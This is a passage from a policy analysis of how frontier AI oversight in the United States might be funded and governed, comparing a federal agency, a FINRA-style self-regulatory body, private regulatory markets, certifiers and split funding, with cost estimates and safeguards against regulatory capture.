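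A second argument is that the technology changes too quickly for legislators. Johnson said that an earlier House report on AI and its legislative proposals had become obsolete, according to Duball. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told reporters that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including to improve safety. These are good reasons not to write detailed technical standards into a statute. They are much weaker reasons to oppose a duty to report incidents or to let public testers in, because such duties do not have to change whenever the models do.

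Trump also doubts that outsiders can examine such complex models, and expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misuse them. The state does lack expertise, but the British institute's work suggests that a government can acquire enough to be useful. America's testing centre has been too small and unstable to show what a well-funded public body could do. Police and intelligence agencies are better at catching criminals than at noticing a fault in a developer's testing before it causes harm.

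Critics think the accord relies too much on the companies' good intentions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation, arguing that developers are taking risks whose harms fall on the public. CSIS adds that the companies' high valuations depend on widespread use of AI, which public mistrust could prevent.

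CSIS also reports that polls show most Americans would prefer the federal government to regulate AI, even if this slowed innovation. This makes the light-touch approach less democratic than the administration's openness about it might suggest, although polls don't measure how much people care. Stigler would have expected this gap between policy and public opinion, because few people choose a president on AI policy alone.

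## Proposals for who should pay for AI oversight

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all asked for outsiders to test frontier models before release. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

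People who want an AI regulator disagree about who should pay for it, who should choose its leaders and who should be able to stop a release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives a much more detailed version of that idea. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes making developers buy regulation from private companies, and the policy analyst Dean Ball proposes a similar but voluntary system. Nguyen and colleagues would split the cost between industry and neutral funders.

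| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the leaders | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency (Amodei) | Taxpayers, if it copied the FAA | The president | The agency, from its first day |
| Standards body (Hassabis) | Frontier developers | Unsettled, but most of the board would be independent | Nobody at first, later the body itself |
| Supervised SRO (Thomas) | Companies that provide computing power | The board, subject to a federal supervisor's veto | The SRO, with appeals to the supervisor and the courts |
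| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Developers, who must buy the service | Each private regulator, under government oversight | The private regulator, if the government gives it that power |
| Private certification (Ball) | Developers that opt in | Each certifier, under a government licence | Nobody, but uncertified developers miss out on legal protection |
| Split funding (Nguyen and colleagues) | Neutral funders for standards, developers for test equipment | Unsettled, with seats for allied governments and public interest groups | Unsettled |

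### A federal agency

The agency Amodei proposes could block model releases from the day it opened. The FAA could have blocked the 737 MAX but approved it because the engineers responsible for judging its safety did not know how much Boeing had changed its software. A new AI agency would need staff who could tell when to block a release, and it would probably have few of them at first. It might approve nearly everything, or hold models back for fear of blame, as reactor developers accuse the NRC of doing with reactors.

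If the agency copied the FAA's funding, Congress would set its budget every year. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the president's power over the agency's leaders is a bigger problem. Gadinis (2026) published *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* the same week Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis argues that *Trump v. Slaughter* left the Federal Reserve as the only federal agency that doesn't answer to the White House. He makes the same objection to Senator John Thune's plan for an office that could block releases and to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a new cabinet agency.

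The recent history of the NRC and the CFPB supports this worry. But a vulnerable agency can still be worth having, because a later president can use the same staff and powers better.

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for giving public officials continuing powers over developers. Under "supervision", officials can demand information from a company and have wide discretion over how to use it, much as bank examiners do. According to the paper, governments should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. The paper concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

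Other regulators' experience supports part of this argument. Gujarat's pollution board used its discretion to find the worst polluters, which a fixed checklist would probably have missed. But the Office of Thrift Supervision also had plenty of discretion and used it to accept Washington Mutual's promises. The hardest condition to meet is that supervision can achieve its goal, because that depends on having skilled supervisors and leaders who will back them.

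*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and co-authors, examines nine auditing systems, including ones in nuclear safety and the life sciences, to work out which checks on AI a government should carry out itself. It recommends that public bodies run the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's management and security, and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. The more dangerous, sensitive and hard to verify the work is, the stronger the case for public testers. Stein and co-authors think a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of staff. The EU AI Office has about 40 people who can examine a frontier model.

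Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new agency that covers competition and data protection as well as safety testing. They argue that AI companies depend on cloud computing, search engines and app stores that Congress never properly regulated, so rules for a few frontier developers would miss much of the problem. A wider remit would also make the agency less dependent on a handful of companies for its knowledge and its staff's future jobs. But an agency with a wide remit can neglect part of it, as Britain's FSA did when it concentrated on consumers and hardly discussed the soundness of banks. An AI agency that received thousands of privacy complaints could easily put off work on a catastrophe that had not happened yet.

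### FINRA's board and record

FINRA's board, which approves a budget funded largely by brokers' fees, has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for industry governors and one for the chief executive, according to FINRA. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward, so neither Congress nor the SEC picks them. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers, argues in its *FINRA Governance Review* that the industry has substantial control over FINRA despite the public majority. Its *FINRA One Pager* (2026) asks Congress to require public appointment of the board and quotes Hester Peirce, a former SEC commissioner, as saying that FINRA lacks the accountability to Congress, the president and the public that government regulators have.

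The SEC's supervision has grown over time. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left too many gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change the exchanges' rules. Congress didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory organization until 1983.

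FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of leniency. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply. In terms of Becker's rule, the expected fine is smaller than the gain from cheating. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The campaign group Better Markets, quoted by Ramzanali and Lenhart, sees little evidence that FINRA can police brokers adequately, even with the SEC's backing.

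Some of these critics have a financial interest. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, and PIABA's members make a living from disputes with brokers. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he ran the department he was criticising. These criticisms don't show that a government agency would have overseen the same 3,200 firms better, and the SEC has its own history of missing frauds. Even so, a regulator with this record is a poor model for a body that has to prevent disasters.

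On 2 November, FINRA asked the SEC to let it end the public majority on its board, so that industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The industry could also have a majority on the committees for finance, nominations and regulatory policy, but not on the audit committee. The public majority dates from 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had neglected its oversight of the Nasdaq market and that traders there had too much influence over the regulator. FINRA argues that this reason no longer applies because its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its enforcement staff and the SEC would still protect its independence.

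FINRA's point about Nasdaq is reasonable, but brokers still have an interest in weak rules. The request also shows that a public majority on a board can be fragile if the body and its supervisor can change it without a new law. Anyone who wants an AI regulator with an independent board should ask Congress to require a public majority in the statute.

### An industry-funded body for AI

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, so that the body could test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Hassabis wants a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*,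 the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. He hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, but the administration's draft order to create an SRO had stalled by August.

The voluntary stage is a weak point. Yoshua Bengio told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for it but wanted a clear plan for making the tests compulsory. Without a date in law, developers could keep arguing that the tests were not ready. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) similarly objects that Trump's September accord lets companies define their own oversight.

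Google had proposed a FINRA-style body called "FARO" in June. Thomas reports that both Google and Hassabis want its rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and accept the results of other countries' tests. That would save work but make every country depend on the least careful tester, much as Europe's aviation regulator relied on the FAA's work on the 737 MAX.

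Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the administration's version. It would create an independent regulator that reports to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. It was still unclear who would pay. By September, Gadinis was saying that the regulator in the Treasury's plan would report to a Treasury official, which would put it closer to the president.

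Bessent's plan would give financial companies as well as AI companies a part in setting safety standards, which could be its best feature. Peltzman's theory implies that an industry gets less of what it wants when another organised group opposes it. Banks are rich and well organised, and they have much to lose if a model helps criminals break into their systems. But they would push mainly for standards on cybersecurity, and no comparably organised group would push for standards on biological weapons or loss of control.

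Thomas fills in most of what the other plans leave out. Every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work that only a handful of models reach, would have to join. His SRO would work like this:

- Independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. A new independent governor needs majority support from the industry governors and, separately, from the sitting independent ones.
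- The SRO's staff draft the rules and test the models, including models that a developer uses only internally. A model must pass before anyone deploys it.
- A federal supervisor approves every rule and the budget, and can veto new governors. If the SRO fails to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor can impose its own.
- The money comes from a charge on companies that provide computing power, who pass it on to their customers. Congress sets upper and lower limits on the charge.

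He would build the supervisor around CAISI, the American testing centre, but separate it from NIST and leave it in the Commerce Department. The supervisor could also enforce the rules directly if the SRO did not. This threat matters to his design because he thinks an SRO left alone would write only the minimum the law required.

### Would Thomas's safeguards work?

Thomas's proposed charge on computing power is a clever answer to the worst problem with industry fees, which is that the regulator depends on a few large payers. The regulator would keep its funding if one developer left or went bankrupt, and the lower limit would stop politicians from underfunding it. The income a regulator loses by offending a company, *L* in the extended form of Laffont and Tirole's condition, would be small.

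It would not be zero, however, because the companies that provide computing power are often the developers or their partners. Google both rents out computers and builds frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon run large cloud businesses and have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. A few of these companies would pay most of the charge, so by Olson's logic they would still have a reason to fight over the budget.

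The rule for choosing independent governors is more worrying. Thomas wants these governors to be people the industry respects, so he gives industry governors a collective veto over every new independent governor. They could use it to keep out anyone with a reputation for being tough. Over several rounds of appointments, this could produce a board that is formally independent but lenient towards developers. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' interests shift over time and the board moves away from public priorities. Letting the industry comment on candidates without blocking them would keep most of the benefit of choosing people it respects.

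Thomas also expects rivalry to help, because each developer finds different rules expensive, so some company should always want a given rule enforced against the others. This could stop the SRO from doing favours for one member. It would do much less to prevent rules that were too weak across the board, since these would save all the members money and a handful of companies can easily agree on what suits them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy supports an AI SRO in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026), but admits that capture is a particular danger with so few members. He wants someone other than the members to decide which companies the rules cover, and Thomas gives that decision to the supervisor.

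Hoefer also proposes that any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renews it. That would let legislators close a failed regulator, but it would also give developers a regular chance to bargain, as drug companies have whenever the FDA's fees come up for renewal. Companies would have less leverage if the regulator instead faced an independent review every five years and continued unless Congress voted to end it.

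### Critics of self-regulation and the replies

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts that self-regulatory organizations could be one part of AI regulation but objects to relying on them alone. Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, worries that such a system would benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, as well as its own rules. An AI equivalent created before Congress passed any AI safety law would have little to enforce except standards that developers had helped write.

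Nguyen and colleagues have more practical objections. Allied governments would hesitate to let an American body funded by companies judge international standards. The body would also have early access to every frontier model, which would make it one of the world's best targets for spies. The science of testing is immature, so a certificate for a particular model on a particular day could soon be worthless. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's continuing process. Certifying the process is sensible when models change every few weeks, but the FAA relied too much on checking Boeing's paperwork, and an AI regulator that certified processes could make the same mistake.

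In his April article, *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, Thomas responds to the charge of capture by pointing out that technology companies already have enormous influence through opaque lobbying. He argues that a self-regulatory organization would replace it with a formal, public process. This is optimistic, because banks sit on the advisory councils of the Federal Reserve and still lobby Congress, and AI developers could just as easily do both.

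Thomas's better argument is that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding, high salaries and faster procedures, but probably never would. He says it has never given a direct regulator all three. Congress came closer than this suggests with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which is funded by fees, sets its own budget and has its own pay scale. But no bank examiner earns close to the $1 million a year that Thomas thinks a good AI engineer costs, so he is probably right about pay.

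Thomas also thinks an SRO would be more independent, because the president could not dismiss its board. The president could still dismiss the head of the supervising agency, which would approve the SRO's rules and budget. Thomas accepts that any supervisor will follow the party in power. A president would therefore find it hard to take over the SRO but fairly easy to obstruct it.

The courts may also not allow the government to supervise an AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) weakly. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected the same firm's broader challenge, Hoefer reports. Frazier argues that loose supervision of an AI SRO would let a private body wield public power with too little accountability, while close supervision would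 bring the delays and procedures that the SRO was meant to avoid.

This makes it harder to treat industry money as a substitute for taxes. Blocking a release could cost a developer billions of dollars, so a court would probably insist that a public official make the final decision. That official would need engineers who could judge whether the SRO was right. The SEC has long supervised SROs but, as Thomas points out, lacks the technical expertise to evaluate models. Under any of these plans, taxpayers or some other public source would have to pay for at least a small expert agency.

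### Private regulators that companies choose

Frazier proposes splitting the work among several private evaluation bodies, each under an existing agency. One might test for cyberattacks under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set a minimum standard for them all. The private bodies could test models and recommend changes, but a federal agency would have to make or promptly review any decision to punish a developer or suspend a model. Frazier admits that developers might try to get their models assigned to whichever body seemed most lenient.

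Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further towards a market. They argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into good rules. Under their plan, the government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. Private regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them, and every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. The government would only have to check whether each regulator was achieving the outcomes.

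In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license private certifiers. A developer that met a certifier's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless or dishonest. The commission would audit the certifiers and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations.

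Competition might well produce better tests, since a private regulator with a faster method could win customers. But it could also win them by being lenient, because a developer that can choose its regulator will compare leniency as well as price. The mortgage lender Countrywide left the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency for the Office of Thrift Supervision, and factories in Gujarat shopped around for auditors until researchers assigned auditors to them.

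The threat of losing its licence is supposed to stop a certifier from approving dangerous models to keep customers. Suppose a certifier earns $20 million a year from each of three developers, and expects to lose one of them if it refuses to certify a dangerous model. If it approves the model, it risks losing its licence and the whole $60 million. If it looks only a year ahead and cares only about money, it will refuse only if the chance of losing its licence is above 20/60, or one in three. The commission would have to catch bad approvals often, which would take nearly as much expertise as certifying the models itself. The commission might also hesitate to close a certifier if there were only two or three, because all that certifier's customers would need a new one at once.

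Measuring outcomes would be even harder. Hadfield and Clark's system suits harms frequent enough to count, such as fraud or privacy breaches, but a private regulator that failed to catch a catastrophic risk might still have perfect results for ten years.

Some states are moving in this direction. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a new Illinois law will require frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and that California is about to start approving and supervising organisations that check AI risks. If developers choose their own auditors, as "hire" suggests, Illinois risks repeating Gujarat's old system. The state could fix much of the problem cheaply by assigning the auditors itself.

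### Splitting the bill

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs that most other proposals combine. Only neutral, non-industry money would fund the specifications that define a safe or properly tested model. Industry money would fund shared test equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that already runs common AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out the evaluations.

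This puts public money where company influence would do the most damage. A company might gain a lot of control over a test's pass mark by paying the people who set it, but it gains little by helping to pay for a computer cluster. Funding equipment can still give companies some influence, because equipment affects what testers can measure. If developers built only tools for testing cyberattacks, evaluators would know less about everything else.

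Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either one. This would deal with the main weakness of Britain's AI Security Institute, which is that its access depends on developers' goodwill. It would work best if a statute required the access, since a developer can ask for easier terms when a contract ends.

They don't insist that the neutral money come from taxes. Charitable foundations could provide some, although a foundation whose donors held shares in AI companies would not be neutral. Taxes would probably have to cover most of it, so Congress could still underfund the standards while industry paid for excellent equipment. An AI law could make developers' contributions depend on a minimum level of public spending, as the FDA's drug fee law does, but legislators who wanted a weak regulator might then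 cut both the public spending and the contributions.

Gadinis offers accounting as a model for keeping standards independent of the industry that pays for them. The profession created an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it like a club. A reformed board took over in 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognise the committee's rules. The board's members gave up their company ties, worked full-time and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who joins the board, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

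That is good evidence that industry money can support a respected standard-setter if the payers can't choose its members. It is weaker evidence on enforcement, because companies still hire the auditors who check whether they follow the standards. Gadinis wants similar auditors for AI, which would create the same weakness.

A pooled fund could avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose and pay their own assessors. Developers, taxpayers or both would pay into the fund, and a public body would assign an assessor to each model at a fixed price. A second team would repeat some of the tests, and assessors who had missed obvious problems would get less work. A similar system made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. It doesn't require a new regulator, so a government could add it to almost any of the other proposals, including Trump's accord. The main obstacle would be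 the shortage of qualified assessors.

### What 300 experts would cost

Stein and co-authors estimate that AI oversight would need hundreds of staff. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million per person, 300 experts would cost $300 million a year, about 30 times CAISI's budget but less than a fifth of FINRA's projected revenue.

The 300 experts would cost very little compared with spending on AI. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its data-centre sales are about $430 billion a year, and the experts would cost about 0.07% of that.

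This comparison is only rough. Thomas's charge would fall on spending on computing power in the United States, while Nvidia sells chips worldwide and is not the only supplier. Its revenue has doubled in a year and could fall as quickly. The $300 million covers only pay, and testing frontier models also requires secure buildings and a lot of computing power. If these tripled the total to $900 million, it would still be about 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

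The benchmark may be too high. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired technical staff with a top advertised salary of about £145,000, or very roughly $200,000. At that salary, 300 people would cost $60 million a year. Some engineers evidently accept much less than a developer would pay them because they value the work or the experience. It is less clear that a regulator could find 300 of them and keep them for more than a year or two.

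Taxpayers could easily afford even the higher figure, since $300 million is less than a dollar for each person in the United States. The case for industry funding therefore depends on fairness rather than cost, because developers create the risk. It would also be hard to persuade Congress to pay engineers $1 million and to keep doing so every year.

### Comparing the safeguards

Most of these proposals could use the same protections against weakness, whoever paid.

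| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | Most relevant evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Officials or auditors who hide what they find | Repeat measurements in Gujarat | A second team needs its own access and experts |
| Higher pay scales | Too few skilled staff | Experienced state bank examiners gave stricter ratings | Cost, and staff who become more attractive to industry |
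| Multi-year budgets | Legislators who punish strictness | The CFPB's first decade | No help against a leader who doesn't want to regulate |
| Mandatory inspections | Leaders who would rather not look | OSHA's randomly chosen inspections | Inspections achieve little without penalties |
| Cooling-off periods | Officials who hope for an industry job | Patent examiners' favours to future employers | Fewer people will take the job |

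Outside review has the strongest evidence behind it because it was part of Gujarat's randomised audit experiment, although its separate effect is unknown. The reviewer would need a legal right to see the models. Otherwise the regulator could deny it access, as the Office of Thrift Supervision denied the FDIC access to Washington Mutual's loan files.

Higher pay is the most direct way to address a lack of capacity. It should reward experience rather than the number of models an evaluator approves or rejects, because performance pay led American regulators to leave for industry sooner. A separate pay scale for technical staff would be a smaller request than a self-regulatory organization (SRO), and Congress has already allowed such a pay scale for bank regulators.

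A budget fixed for several years protects a regulator from legislators who want to punish it for one unpopular decision. Thomas's minimum charge would provide this protection for a self-regulatory organization, and a multi-year appropriation would provide it for an agency. But a fixed budget can't stop a regulator's own leader from declining the money, as the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

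Mandatory inspections would help against a leader of that kind. A similar rule in Gujarat led to wasted visits, but that matters less in AI because there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect all of them every year and still spend extra time on the most worrying. The law could also require the regulator to publish its findings and explain any decision not to act, which would have made it harder for the Office of Thrift Supervision to defend its inaction.

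Cooling-off periods, which bar officials for a year or two from joining a company they have regulated, are the hardest to get right. The patent study suggests that the hope of a job can bias decisions, but an engineer may refuse a post that makes her unemployable afterwards. One solution is to pay people while they wait. If 15% of the 300 experts left each year and each received six months' pay at Thomas's benchmark, the payments would cost $22.5 million a year, or 7.5% of the payroll.

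Restrictions on people coming from industry can do even more harm. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its original choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A regulator that rejected everyone who had worked in the industry would lose many of the people who understand frontier models best. It would do better to hire them and keep them away from their former employer's models for a time, which is easier when a second team can take over that work.
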